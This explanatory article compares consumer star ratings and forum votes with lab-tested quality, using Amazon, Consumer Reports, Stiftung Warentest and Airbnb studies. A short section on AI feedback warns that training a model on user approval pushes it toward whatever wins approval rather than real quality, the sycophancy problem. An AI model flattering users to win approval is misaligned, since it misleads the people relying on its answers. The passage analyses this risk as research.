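# Consumer star ratings and community votes compared with independently measured quality

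## What a rating records and how it can be checked against quality

Online shops, marketplaces, review sites and question-and-answer forums collect users' opinions of items such as toasters, drivers, films and programming advice, and publish the combined results. A rating is the score one user gives an item, most often one to five stars, and the average rating is the mean of those scores. People use the published results as a guide to quality. For some items, these results can be checked against an independent quality measure, which is a judgement made without using the ratings, such as a laboratory test of a toaster or a critics' tasting of a wine. Poor judgement among users is only one of several possible causes of a weak match between the two.

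### Stars, votes and thumbs

Amazon asks a buyer for one to five stars, a headline, and an account of how they used the product and what they liked or disliked. It does not ask for a comparison with a rival product, and few buyers could make one, since most people own one coffee maker at a time. Bart de Langhe, a marketing professor, compared Amazon's stars with test results. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study*, he said that a proper evaluation compares the alternatives side by side under the same conditions, using measuring instruments, and that nobody can assume people do this before they rate. Buyers must also decide for themselves whether to consider price. One may rate how good a kettle is, and another how good it is for the money. The economic model in *Pricing for the Stars* treats these as the two ends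 of a scale.

Amazon gives more weight to newer reviews and to those from confirmed buyers when it calculates the score on a product page, so a researcher who takes the plain mean of the stars may get a slightly different number from the one shoppers see.

On Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, users vote posts up or down. A help page on the site tells them that an upvote marks a post as interesting, well-researched and useful, so a single vote combines three judgements. The same page also recommends upvotes as a way to thank the author. Acceptance is a narrower judgement, made only by the person who asked the question. According to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, it means only that the answer worked for the asker personally. Some askers never come back to accept an answer, and those who do may leave the mark where it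 is when a better answer arrives.

Makers of AI assistants collect feedback through thumbs up or down, emoji reactions and choices between two replies. Under Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a design guideline from Amazon Web Services, users give a thumbs up or down to report whether a reply was helpful. A thumbs-down opens a box with reasons to tick but a thumbs-up does not, so the developer learns less about why users approve than about why they object. In Meta's assistant, a user can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of replies receive a heart.

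Researchers can also infer approval from what the user types next. Under the labelling instructions in *WildReward* (2026), a follow-up such as "Okay, next question" counts as neutral, and only messages with clear warmth or interest get positive grades. When a message is unclear, the labeller may grade the reply itself on its merits. The resulting score mixes the user's approval with the labeller's estimate of quality, which makes a match between approval and quality harder to interpret.

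### Who decides what quality is

Independent measures of quality also have problems. Most are composites, in which a tester scores several characteristics, gives each a weight and adds up the weighted scores. *The Concept and Measurement of Product Quality* describes a test of ten sofa beds from four shops, in which the investigator scored looks, comfort as a sofa, comfort as a bed, durability, safety and more. The investigator also chose the weights, and nothing about a sofa bed determines how much comfort should count relative to durability.

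The choice of weights can decide the ranking. Suppose three sofa beds score 9, 7 and 4 for comfort and 3, 6 and 8 for durability. A tester who puts 80% of the weight on comfort gets totals of 7.8, 6.8 and 4.8. Putting 80% on durability gives 4.2, 6.2 and 7.2, which reverses the order. In *Generalizing the Sensitivity Conditions in an Overall Index of Product Quality*, Kopalle and Hoffman (1992) worked out the general conditions under which two weightings of the same characteristics produce negatively correlated totals. With positive weights, this can happen only if some characteristics trade off against each other, as comfort and durability do here. The weights matter much less when products that do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

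*Navigating by the stars*, by de Langhe, Philip Fernbach and Donald Lichtenstein, reports that consumer researchers most often measure objective quality with scores from Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that buys and tests products. Consumer Reports' *Buying Guide 2025* (2025) explains that its current Overall Score combines performance tests with surveys of the organisation's members, and its *What Goes Into CR's Overall Score for Cars* lists owner satisfaction as one component of the score for cars. To that extent, comparing the score with star ratings means comparing some users' opinions with those of other users, which would tend to make the star ratings look more accurate than they are.

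Experts also disagree with one another. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe a Swiss field experiment in which one patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. The experimenters classed those recommendations as fraud because dentists earn money from treatment, but honest mistakes would be just as harmful to a study that used a single dentist's opinion as its benchmark.

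### Shared tastes, divided tastes and things buyers cannot judge

Two items differ vertically if everyone would agree which is better. For example, a smoke alarm that detects smoke sooner is better than one that detects it later. Two items differ horizontally if the better one depends on a person's taste, as with a firm mattress and a soft one. Most products differ in both ways.

In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) tested ratings in small artificial markets. Participants chose between two paid quizzes and a safe payment, and those who took a quiz could rate it from one to five stars for later participants. In one set of markets, the same quiz was easier for everyone. In the other, the better quiz depended on whether the participant was under 30 or over 50, and each market had 15 people from each group. Ratings raised earnings when the same quiz was better for everyone.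 When the better quiz differed by age, ratings left average earnings unchanged and shifted money towards whichever age group they happened to favour. Because 97% of participants rated the quiz they took and their scores followed what they had earned, the individual ratings were informative, but averaging them across two groups with opposite needs removed that information.

Checking ratings against an independent measure therefore makes most sense for vertical differences, which is why the 120 product categories in *Navigating by the stars* are all of that kind. Critics and the public, by contrast, may disagree about a novel without either being wrong.

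Economists also sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge search goods by inspecting them before purchase, and experience goods by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. Phillip Nelson introduced the distinction in 1970. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge well even after using them. The standard examples are medical treatment and car repair.

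The reason is that customers can see afterwards whether the problem is gone, but not whether a smaller repair would have been enough (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*). Balafoutas and Kerschbamer give the example of a leaking cooler in a car. If the mechanic changes only the gasket when the whole cooler needed replacing, the leak returns within days and the customer finds out. If the mechanic replaces the whole cooler when a new gasket would have been enough, the car runs perfectly and the satisfied customer may leave five stars. Ratings can therefore reveal too little treatment, but they reveal almost nothing about unnecessary repairs or charges for work the mechanic never did.

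One product can belong in all three classes. A parent sees the colour of a child's car seat in the shop and learns within a week whether the straps are awkward, but will probably never find out how well the seat protects in a crash.

### Correlation and pairwise agreement

Studies usually report the match between ratings and quality as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect straight line). Pairwise agreement is easier to picture. It is the share of pairs of items in which the higher-rated item also has the higher independent score, and guessing gives 50%. Statisticians call an agreeing pair concordant, a term used in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kendall tau metric*. Kendall's tau is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant ones.

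If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, one number converts into the other:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

To derive the formula, we draw two items at random and subtract one item's rating and test score from the other's. The pair agrees when the two differences have the same sign. These differences also follow a normal distribution, with the same correlation r. If we rescale them so that their cloud of points becomes circular, the region where both differences are positive is a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), out of a full turn of 2π. The region where both are negative is a wedge of the same size, and adding the two shares gives the formula. In *Kendall's Tau for Elliptical Distributions*, Lindskog, McNeil and Schmock (2001) trace the calculation to the 1880s and 1890s and prove that it holds for a wider family of distributions, including some with many more extreme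 values than the normal.

| Correlation r | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.22 | 57% |
| 0.4 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 1 | 100% |

The University of Colorado Boulder reported that Amazon's stars put 57% of pairs in the right order, which corresponds to an r of about 0.22. Even a correlation of 0.6, which most social scientists would call strong, leaves three pairs in ten in the wrong order.

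Converting star ratings into pairwise comparisons is approximate. Averages often cluster near the top of the scale, and if two products both show 4.5 stars, the pair can't be counted as agreeing or disagreeing with measured quality. Pairwise agreement also counts every pair equally, so a rating system that ranked all the really bad products last and the rest at random could get a mediocre score, even though it would help shoppers avoid the bad ones.

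### Noise and narrow comparisons

Reliability is how far a measure would give the same result if repeated. Low reliability on either side pulls the observed correlation below the true one, an effect called attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of tests)

Suppose users' opinions of products have a true correlation of 0.6 with quality, and that average ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and tests a reliability of 0.8. The observed correlation is then 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.38, and pairwise agreement drops from 70% to 62%, even though users' underlying judgement is the same.

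The reliability of an average rating depends heavily on how many ratings it includes. In the model of Bohren and colleagues, a sensible shopper gives an average of n ratings a weight of τ²/(τ² + σ²/n), where τ is the standard deviation of true quality across products and σ is the standard deviation of individual ratings of the same product. This weight is also the average's reliability. If τ is 0.3 stars and σ is 1.2 stars, the reliability is 0.06 for one rating, 0.5 for sixteen and 0.86 for a hundred.

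Collecting more ratings reduces only random error. If the people who leave ratings differ from those who don't (selection bias), the next thousand ratings will be biased in the same direction as the first thousand. The average becomes highly reliable but remains inaccurate, and the attenuation formula does not account for this bias.

Comparing only similar products also lowers r, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Quality varies less but the noise in the ratings stays the same, so noise makes up a larger share of the variation in ratings. If quality varies only a fraction u as much among the items studied as in the whole market, the correlation becomes ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²). With r at 0.6 and the spread of quality cut in half, the correlation falls to 0.35, or 61% agreement. This lower figure understates users' ability to tell good helmets from bad ones, but it is the relevant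 one for a shopper choosing among four helmets of the same price and nearly equal quality.

### Approval as a training signal

A training signal is a number that a training process pushes a model to increase. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The developer gives the model a prompt, scores its replies, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Training on user approval means letting that approval contribute to the score. Because so few users react to any given reply, Han and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the chance of a heart and used its prediction as one part of the score. A shopper who distrusts a 4.6 can ignore it, but a model trained on approval shifts towards whatever earns approval, whether or not that is quality. Shops and forums offer evidence on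 how far approval can differ from quality, because somebody has separately measured the quality of many of their items. Like the buyer with one coffee maker, a user who rates a reply usually has no other reply to compare it with. If they asked about a rash or a tenancy agreement, the reply may also be a credence good.

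## Amazon stars against laboratory test scores

In *Navigating by the stars*, de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein compared Consumer Reports scores for 1,272 products with 344,157 ratings from Amazon customers. The products came from 120 categories, including bike helmets, blood pressure monitors, headphones, sunscreen and smoke alarms. According to TED's *Use online reviews to decide what to buy?* (2019), de Langhe became interested in the question after buying a car seat for his newborn son. In the shop, he read largely positive online reviews of a $300 seat from a well-known brand and bought it instead of a $50 seat from an unknown brand. He later learned that Consumer Reports had given the $50 seat significantly higher scores for crash protection and ease of use.

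### Agreement with Consumer Reports

A pairwise agreement of 57% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. Squaring that correlation shows that the stars account for only about 5% of the variation in test scores.

When two products differed by more than one star, the higher-rated one did better in the tests only about 65% of the time, according to The Conversation's *How to split the good from the bad in online reviews*. *The Daily Stat from Harvard Business* (2015) reports that price predicted Consumer Reports scores better than the stars did.

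In about a third of the categories the correlation was negative, meaning that products with better test scores tended to have fewer stars, according to *User Ratings Are Unreliable* (Low, 2016), a repost of an article by Cathleen O'Grady for the technology site Ars Technica. That is close to what we'd expect if stars were an equally weak guide to quality in every category, because the categories were small, with fewer than eleven products each on average. If the true correlation were 0.22 everywhere, chance alone would make the measured correlation negative in a bit more than a quarter of categories with eleven products, and more often in smaller ones. For the same reason, a high correlation in one category is poor evidence that its ratings deserve more trust.

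### Resale prices

The researchers also collected resale values from two independent sources, because Amazon's customers might simply weight a product's characteristics differently from the testers at Consumer Reports. De Langhe told CU Boulder (2016) that products keep more of their value when they perform better and last longer, so if stars reflect quality, they should correlate positively with resale values.

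Average Amazon ratings failed to predict resale values, and The Fiscal Times reports that they did worse than Consumer Reports scores. Resale values are useful evidence because people who buy used goods set those prices with their own money, and no tester decides how much each feature counts. If Consumer Reports measured things that only its engineers cared about, its scores probably wouldn't track the price of a used camera or vacuum cleaner.

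Resale value is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a fashionable brand can hold its price for reasons unrelated to performance. But that would probably make star ratings match resale value more closely, because premium brands also get higher ratings.

### Price and brand

When the researchers held the Consumer Reports score constant, they found that more expensive products and products from more prestigious brands tended to have more stars. In the article that Low reposted, O'Grady reports that brand image explained much more of the variation in ratings than quality did.

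A high price or a famous name may change how buyers judge what they bought. Alternatively, expensive products may be better in ways that Consumer Reports doesn't score, such as looks or the feel of the materials, and buyers correctly report that they like them. Existing ratings can't separate these explanations because prices weren't assigned at random, but experiments that vary the price of the same product can.

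On either reading, shoppers seem to misunderstand how price affects star ratings. An earlier version of *Navigating by the stars*, which covered 1,280 products in 121 categories, also surveyed consumers, who believed that ratings reflect value, meaning quality minus price. They would therefore expect a high price to lower a product's rating, but in the data expensive products gained stars.

### How far shoppers trust the average

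The researchers tested whether people treat average ratings as a weak signal of quality, in which case the ratings would do little damage. Participants looked up pairs of products on Amazon and judged which one Consumer Reports would rate higher. In a follow-up, participants simply judged which product was of better quality, with no mention of Consumer Reports. In both versions, they relied very strongly on the average rating, even for products with only a few reviews.

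Participants also gave the average star rating far more weight than price or the number of ratings, both when they judged quality and when they said what they would buy. The researchers call this an "illusion of validity", a psychologists' term for having more confidence in a cue than its accuracy justifies. If participants had treated stars only as a sign of how much people enjoy a product, they should have discounted them when asked the follow-up question about quality, but they didn't.

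The more ratings a product has, the more a shopper should trust its average, whether that average is good or bad. The previous section gave an average of sixteen ratings a weight of 0.5 and an average of a hundred a weight of 0.86. Suppose that products of a certain kind average 4.0 stars. If two of them show 4.4, one with sixteen ratings and the other with a hundred, the best estimates of their true averages are 4.2 and 4.34, so the one with more ratings is the better choice. If both show 3.6, the best estimates are 3.8 and 3.66, so the one with fewer ratings is the better choice.

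Stanford University's *Online consumers choose inferior products despite evidence of their poor quality* describes research by Derek Powell, then a postdoctoral fellow there, in which people choosing between two products tended to favour the one with more reviews even though it was worse. According to Powell, most people fail at a simple statistical task. They seem to treat the number of reviews as a sign of popularity, when they should use it to judge how far to trust the average rating.

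### The German comparison

Sarah Köcher and Sören Köcher, marketing researchers in Dortmund, made a similar comparison in 2018 using scores from Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer organisation that tests products. They began with 2,473 electronic products in more than 300 categories, all tested between 2014 and 2017. They could compare test results with Amazon ratings for 1,322 of them, in 224 categories such as televisions, smartphones and vacuum cleaners. TU Dortmund University's *Should We Trust the Stars?* reports that the test winner also had the best average rating in only 69 of the 224 categories.

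That is 31%, and whether it is low depends on how often a random pick would match. The categories had 5.9 products each on average. If every category had exactly that many, a random pick would find the test winner 17% of the time (1/5.9), or in 38 categories. The categories presumably differed in size, which raises that rate because small categories add more lucky matches than large ones take away. For example, if half the categories had two products and the rest had about ten, random picks would match in 30% of them. The stars' advantage over guesswork could therefore be anywhere from 14 percentage points to almost nothing.

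Picking the winner is also harder than ordering a pair, since a product that comes second out of six counts as a miss. If every category had six products and both sets of scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.22 would match the winners about 25% of the time, and matching them 31% of the time would require a correlation of roughly 0.35. If the categories varied in size, a lower correlation would be enough to reach 31%. The German result therefore fits a weak positive relationship much like the American one, even though the testers, country and mix of products were different.

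The German researchers also found that stars and test results agreed less the longer a product had been on the market, and among older products they could no longer detect any correlation. Random error is an unlikely explanation, because older products have usually collected more ratings, which should make their averages more reliable. Something must be changing in who rates the product, what they compare it with, or how much effort the seller puts into its reviews. A television that earned five stars in its first year may also keep them after better televisions have arrived, although this alone would weaken the correlation only if it affected some products in a category more than others.

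Finally, they found that the higher a product's average rating, the less its actual quality influenced purchasing decisions. Sören Köcher concluded that high averages seem, to some extent, to obscure quality, which fits the American experiments. If shoppers treat a high average as enough evidence of quality, they have less reason to look at anything else.

### Was a low correlation to be expected?

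The *Journal of Consumer Research* published the American study with three commentaries and a reply, *Star wars* (de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016). Russell Winer and Peter Fader, who work on statistical models of markets, questioned whether low correlations were surprising and argued that the results were neither insightful nor important. De Langhe and colleagues replied that the two had fundamentally misunderstood their goals and that the criticisms did not hold up. They claimed that consumers trust average ratings as indicators of performance much more than they should. A statistician may well expect a low correlation, but the participants in the experiments did not behave as though they expected one.

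If the correlation is low mostly because of random error, Amazon's customers may still be good judges of quality, and the remedy is to collect more ratings. We can check this by applying the attenuation formula in reverse, starting from the observed correlation of 0.22. The table again assumes, for illustration, a reliability of 0.8 for the tests, a spread of 0.3 stars between products, and a spread of 1.2 stars between individual ratings of one product.

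| Ratings per product | Reliability of the average | Correlation without noise | Pairwise agreement without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 58% |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 59% |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 76% |

The products in the study had an average of 271 ratings each, and with that many, noise accounts for almost none of the gap. But this average is misleading because a few popular products probably collected a large share of the ratings, and the researchers concluded that many products had too few ratings for a reliable average. Still, for noise to hide a true correlation of 0.6, the typical product would need to have only about three ratings. That number rises to thirteen if products within a category are assumed to differ by only 0.15 stars in buyers' true opinion, and many products may have had thirteen ratings or fewer.

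The data allow a more direct check without guessing the spreads. Ratings agreed better with Consumer Reports for products with many ratings, and worse for those with few or widely varying ones. But even among products with many very similar ratings, the ratings did not correlate particularly well with the test scores. Noise therefore explains some of the disagreement, but probably less than half.

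The remaining factors include price and brand, fake reviews, real differences in what people value, and who chooses to write a review. The Conversation cites a large retailer where only 1.5% of buyers left a review. In TED's article, de Langhe argues that buyers with extreme opinions are the most likely to leave reviews, and that a random sample of buyers would give more three-star ratings.

*Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (2016) separates reviews that customers write on their own initiative from those they write after the shop emails them a request. The great majority of Amazon reviews were unprompted when de Langhe and his co-authors did their work. To measure how much selection bias matters, the paper proposes comparing both kinds of review with Consumer Reports scores and resale values. If the requested reviews agreed clearly better with those measures, selection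 bias would be a large part of the problem, and a shop could reduce it cheaply.

In October 2019 Amazon began letting customers leave a star rating with one tap and no written review. Which?'s *How to use Amazon reviews* cites an analysis by the e-commerce research firm Marketplace Pulse, which found that the average number of reviews for products in the top 100 rose from just over 4,000 in 2019 to nearly 25,000 in December 2020, while their average rating rose from 4.1 to 4.4. With so many ratings, random error in those averages is negligible. One-tap ratings may also bring in satisfied customers who would never have written a review, which could reduce selection bias, but a higher average leaves less room at the top of the scale to distinguish good products from very good ones. Both the American and the German comparisons predate the change, so their exact percentages may not hold for today's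 stars.

### Does tested performance matter to buyers?

Itamar Simonson, a marketing professor at Stanford, raised a more basic objection in *Imperfect Progress*. He argued that user reviews often greatly improve consumers' ability to estimate quality, that people decide for themselves how to combine reviews with other sources, and that only a small minority use Consumer Reports. He also questioned the research's purpose and evidence, and thought its conclusions were overstated. De Langhe and his co-authors took him to be asking whether objective performance matters, and answered that it does.

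The answer surely differs between products. People buy smoke alarms to detect fires, and a buyer who has never had a fire can't know whether theirs works well, so owners' satisfaction doesn't justify a five-star rating for an alarm that responds slowly. With headphones, comfort and looks are a large part of what people pay for, and a listener who prefers the pair with the worse test score hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Simonson's objection is therefore strong for headphones but weak for smoke alarms, and the figure of 57% across 120 categories averages over both kinds of product.

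The possibility that buyers care about things Consumer Reports doesn't measure also doesn't invalidate the shopper experiments, in which participants who had to judge a product's quality used the stars to do so. And Consumer Reports scores predict resale values better than other buyers' opinions do, which would be odd if buyers had no interest in what Consumer Reports measures.

Robert Kozinets, who studies consumers with qualitative methods, pointed out that the study covered only a narrow part of consumer experience, and the authors agreed. Their data reduce each product's reviews to an average, while a shopper can read the text and see how the ratings are distributed. O'Grady notes that if a handful of reviewers out of hundreds describe the same fault, a shopper gets a rough idea of how often the product fails, which a single test score can't provide. Suppose 12 out of 400 reviews of a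 coffee maker report that the pump failed within six months. The true failure rate may not be 3%, because owners of broken machines have more reason to write, but a laboratory that tested one or two machines for a few weeks might have missed the fault.

So the low agreement is evidence against relying on the average rating, but we can infer much less from it about people who read reviews carefully. Assessing them would require an experiment in which some participants see only the stars, others also read the text, and both groups predict the test results.

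### Whether ratings leave buyers better off

Ratings can help people choose even when they measure quality poorly. In the artificial markets that Bohren and colleagues ran, 70.5% of the participants who took a quiz chose the one with the higher average rating. Those who followed the ratings earned 25.5% more on average than those who didn't. Participants chose whether to follow the ratings, so some of that difference may reflect other differences between the two groups. These markets were also close to a best case for ratings, since nearly everyone left one and participants knew little else about the quizzes.

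The most detailed estimate for a real market comes from Reimers and Waldfogel (2021), who studied books on Amazon in *Digitization and Pre-purchase Information*. They first measured how much stars affect sales. Popular books sell more and get more praise, so simply comparing ratings with sales would not show whether higher ratings cause higher sales. But the same book has different ratings on Amazon's American, Canadian and British sites, and those ratings change at different times. Reimers and Waldfogel followed 21,546 editions through 2018 and compared how each book's sales moved across the three sites as its ratings there changed. A 1% higher rating raised sales by about 0.63%.

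They then estimated what readers would have expected from each book without stars, using its publisher, its genre and the author's previous experience. These facts explained about a third of the variation in ratings. The rest is information readers would have lacked, and the economists calculated its value as consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. Amazon's stars added $35.83 million of surplus in the United States in 2018, while professional newspaper reviews added $3.18 million. Almost all the gain came from readers switching from worse books to better ones.

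Critics' reviews added less in total than the stars, mainly because critics review so few books. On the books that newspapers reviewed, the stars added only $1.68 million, about half as much as the reviews.

The calculation assumes the very thing that de Langhe and his co-authors dispute. Reimers and Waldfogel treat a book's star rating as its true quality, so a switch to a higher-rated book counts as an improvement by definition. It isn't hard to work out how much depends on this. Let s be the extra amount a reader is willing to pay for a book after seeing its stars, and let t be how much more the book is really worth to that reader than they would have expected without them. Both can be negative. If demand is a straight line with slope m, the reader buys s/m more, and the change in surplus is:

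gain = (t × s − s²/2)/m

If the stars are exactly right, t equals s and the gain is s²/2m. The economists use this triangle in a simpler version of their estimate, which comes to $37.66 million. If only a fraction β of what the stars indicate is real on average, the average gain is 2β − 1 times as large. At a β of 0.75 the gain is halved, to about $19 million. At 0.5 it is zero, and below that readers would be better off if Amazon hid the stars, because they lose more by overreacting to undeserved praise than they gain from the part that is true.

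For novels, a β near 1 is defensible, since for most readers a good book is one they enjoy. For car seats and smoke alarms it could be far lower. The shopper experiments matter as much as the correlation because β depends on how strongly people react to the stars as well as on how informative the stars are. The same weak signal can therefore help cautious shoppers and hurt trusting ones. A shopper choosing between two kettles at the same price loses nothing by taking the one with more stars, which will be the better one slightly more often than not. Shoppers lose when they pay extra for the stars or ignore better information because of them, as de Langhe did when he bought the $300 car seat.

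One way around the circularity is to measure satisfaction without using ratings. *Information and the Welfare Benefits from Differentiated Products* (Reimers, Riedl and Waldfogel, 2025) does this for video games, using hours of play to indicate how much a buyer got out of each purchase. It estimates that fully informed buyers would spend half as much on games, and that their surplus would rise by more than their total current spending. Sophisticated predictions tailored to each player would deliver roughly 40% of that benefit and cut spending by a fifth.

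## How price, expectations and taste enter a rating

People tend to rate a product against what they expected of it, so an honest buyer who expects more of a better product can give it fewer stars than a worse one. In an interview with CU Boulder Today, the marketing researcher Nicholas Reinholtz gave the example of $500 headphones, which a buyer may rate one star for any problem. The same buyer might forgive that problem in a $20 pair.

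In 1999, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked people to rate how large a number was on a ten-point scale. One group gave 9 an average rating of 5.13, while a separate group gave 221 only 3.10, probably because the first group compared 9 with other single-digit numbers and the second compared 221 with other three-digit numbers. In *User-Generated Star Ratings Are Not Inherently Comparable*, Meister and Reinholtz (2022) argue that star ratings have the same weakness, because buyers rate one product at a time and shoppers then use the ratings to compare several.

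### A better-paid task with fewer stars

To test this, they hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to count the zeros in ten grids. The task had two versions, which differed only in the bonus for each correct answer. Both paid 5 cents with a probability of 90%, but otherwise the better version paid 25 cents and the worse one paid 4. The better version therefore paid 7 cents on average against 4.9, and could never pay less than the other. But most workers in both versions got 5 cents, which was disappointing for those who might have had 25 and good news for those who might have had 4. The 201 workers gave the better version 3.73 stars and the worse one 4.44.

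New participants then chose between the two tasks. Of those who saw only the pay, 4.3% chose the worse task, compared with 92.3% of those who saw only the stars. The higher figure doesn't show poor reasoning, because the experimenters had told participants that the tasks were extremely similar, and this group had only the stars to go on. Among participants who saw both the pay and the stars, 15.1% chose the worse task, so most people ignored the stars when they had better information, but a noticeable minority didn't.

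Meister and Reinholtz tested whether workers had in fact enjoyed the worse-paid task more because it spared them the disappointment. They had 100 people do both tasks and then choose one to repeat, and 82 chose the better-paid one. The stars therefore disagreed with the preferences of people who had tried both, which matters for the argument that user ratings capture enjoyment where laboratory tests capture only performance.

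Written reviews did not solve the problem. In a further experiment with hypothetical choices, adding reviews helped people who otherwise saw only the stars, although most still chose the worse task. Reviews led to worse choices among people who could also see the pay. Reviewers had the same expectations when they wrote the text as when they chose the stars, so they had little reason to explain those expectations.

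Review text seems more useful for narrower questions. Meister and Reinholtz, in *Online Reviews*, showed people pairs of blenders, gas grills and blood glucose meters that had similar overall scores from Consumer Reports but different scores on individual features. People who read reviews judged which product was better on a given feature more accurately than people who saw only stars or the manufacturer's information. A shopper can learn from reviews that a blender is hard to clean but still not know that its buyers expected more of it than buyers of the rival model did.

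### Expectations in real markets

The researchers designed the counting task to disappoint people, so it shows that the ranking can reverse but not that it often does. *Consumers Believe Star Ratings are Comparable Even When They are Not* (Meister and Reinholtz, 2022) adds evidence from a real market. Across five laboratory studies and more than 400,000 Airbnb observations, it found that products get lower ratings when expectations are higher, and that people lean towards the higher-rated product even when it is demonstrably worse.

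Airbnb also raises expectations directly, by giving some hosts a "Superhost" badge. In *Quality Certifications Influence User-Generated Ratings*, Meister and Reinholtz (2025) analyzed more than 1.5 million ratings and found that properties with the badge received lower ratings. Luck could also explain this, because hosts need high ratings to earn the badge. Some will earn it after a lucky run, and their ratings would then fall anyway. Comparing the same property's ratings on Vrbo, a rival site, helps rule out a real decline in the property, which guests on both sites would notice. The comparison is less useful for ruling out luck, because the end of a lucky run on Airbnb would not affect ratings on Vrbo. The three follow-up experiments are therefore important. In them, the badge could even reduce the share of people who chose a property, because the lower ratings deterred more people than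 the badge attracted.

Circumstances can also change a rating even when the product and its reputation stay the same. Meister and Reinholtz (2025), in *Quality in Context*, found that ratings of rain jackets at the outdoor retailer REI varied with rain, while temperature did not affect ratings of bicycles, tents or skis. This effect seems to be smaller when reviewers explicitly think about the circumstances, so a shop might reduce it by asking reviewers about the conditions in which they used the product.

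### Price as a cost and as a sign of quality

A higher price can lower a rating because the buyer got less for the money and may also have expected more. Ying Zeng, Thomas Hsee and Christopher Hsee studied the combined effect in a paper that Hsee (2025) lists as *A rater-reader inconsistency*. According to CU Boulder's *You're probably misreading online reviews. Here's why*, they ran six studies with products such as power banks, home projectors and maps. One group rated products they had used, and a separate group of prospective buyers interpreted the ratings.

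Raters judged the more expensive products more harshly. Readers took the stars as a measure of quality alone, so they underestimated the quality of the expensive products and sometimes thought the cheaper ones were better. The error shrank when readers consciously considered how price had affected the ratings. Zeng, who studies the subject, says that she also adjusts too little for price.

Zeng describes a rating as a judgement of quality relative to price. *Why Do Product Prices Affect Review Ratings?*, a study of a Japanese hotel booking site, supports an explanation based more on expectations. Price had a larger effect on ratings when guests were less certain about quality, as we'd expect if they used the price to guess how good the hotel would be. If they were only rewarding a bargain, price should have mattered just as much at hotels whose quality they already knew. Getting a bargain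 was not itself a primary reason for a higher rating. The Superhost results also fit this explanation, since a badge can raise expectations without raising the price.

Sellers can raise their ratings by offering discounts. In the *Harvesting Ratings* model, customers leave a good rating when they get enough value for money, which gives firms a reason to consider future ratings when they set prices. A new seller can start with a low price, collect good ratings and then raise the price, and later shoppers will see the old ratings beside the new price. The Japanese study found that introductory prices can substantially change how new hotels rank against one another. The reverse happens in a sale, when a discounted projector still has ratings from people who paid full price.

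### Why expensive products still had more stars on Amazon

On Amazon, more expensive products had more stars than cheaper ones with the same Consumer Reports score. This seems to contradict Zeng's result, but a higher price can be linked to higher or lower ratings for several reasons, and comparing different products does not capture the same reasons as changing the price of one product.

| Reason | Effect on stars | Experiment that changes one product's price | Comparison of different products |
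|---|---|---|---|
| The expensive product has merits the tests miss | Up | No | Yes |
| Only people who particularly want it buy it | Up | No, if participants don't choose what to rate | Yes |
| The price persuades buyers that it is good | Up | Yes | Yes |
| Buyers expected more | Down | Yes | Yes |
| Buyers got less for their money | Down | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a $200 coffee maker and a $50 one have equal test scores, but the $200 one looks better and feels more solid, which adds half a star to its rating. If its higher price raises expectations and lowers its rating by 0.2 stars, it still rates 0.3 stars above the $50 one. Raising the price of the $50 machine to $200 without improving its look or feel would lower its rating by 0.2 stars. A more expensive product can therefore have a higher rating even when price itself lowers ratings, and neither result means that buyers are indifferent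 to price.

The second row of the table comes from *Pricing for the Stars*, in which a higher price worsens value for money but also leaves only the customers with a strong taste for the product. Ratings can therefore rise or fall with price, depending on which effect is larger. Restaurants can be used to test this in a real market, because their prices change while much else stays the same. Meister and Reinholtz cite work by Michael Luca and Oren Reshef, who found that price increases of 3% to 9% lowered a restaurant's Yelp rating.

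Imperfect tests add a little to the positive relationship between price and star ratings on Amazon. If the tests have a reliability of 0.8 and price has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, then among products with the same test score, those priced one standard deviation higher will be about an eighth of a standard deviation better. Buyers who notice the difference will give the better products more stars.

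Zeng advises shoppers to give expensive products with slightly lower ratings the benefit of the doubt. The Amazon data support a version of this advice for a different reason. Price predicted Consumer Reports scores better than stars did, which in a linear model implies that, among products with the same stars, the more expensive ones tend to do better in the tests. This doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to justify the price.

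### Averages over people who want different things

An average rating would combine the views of people with different tastes even if everyone had the same expectations and paid the same price. Bohren and colleagues set up quiz markets in which participants paid £1.70 to take a quiz and earned £0.45 for each correct answer, so the researchers could measure in pounds how well a quiz suited each person. They registered their main predictions before collecting the data. They ran 14 separate copies of each kind of market. In each copy, 30 people arrived one at a time and saw only the ratings left by earlier arrivals in that copy.

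When one quiz was easier for everyone, the last 15 arrivals earned 14% more than people who saw no ratings. Among those who took a quiz, the share choosing the easier one rose from 32% to 73%. The starting share was unusually low because people liked the label "Blue", which was on the harder quiz, and this left more room for ratings to improve choices. The first 15 arrivals had no measurable gain because few ratings had accumulated.

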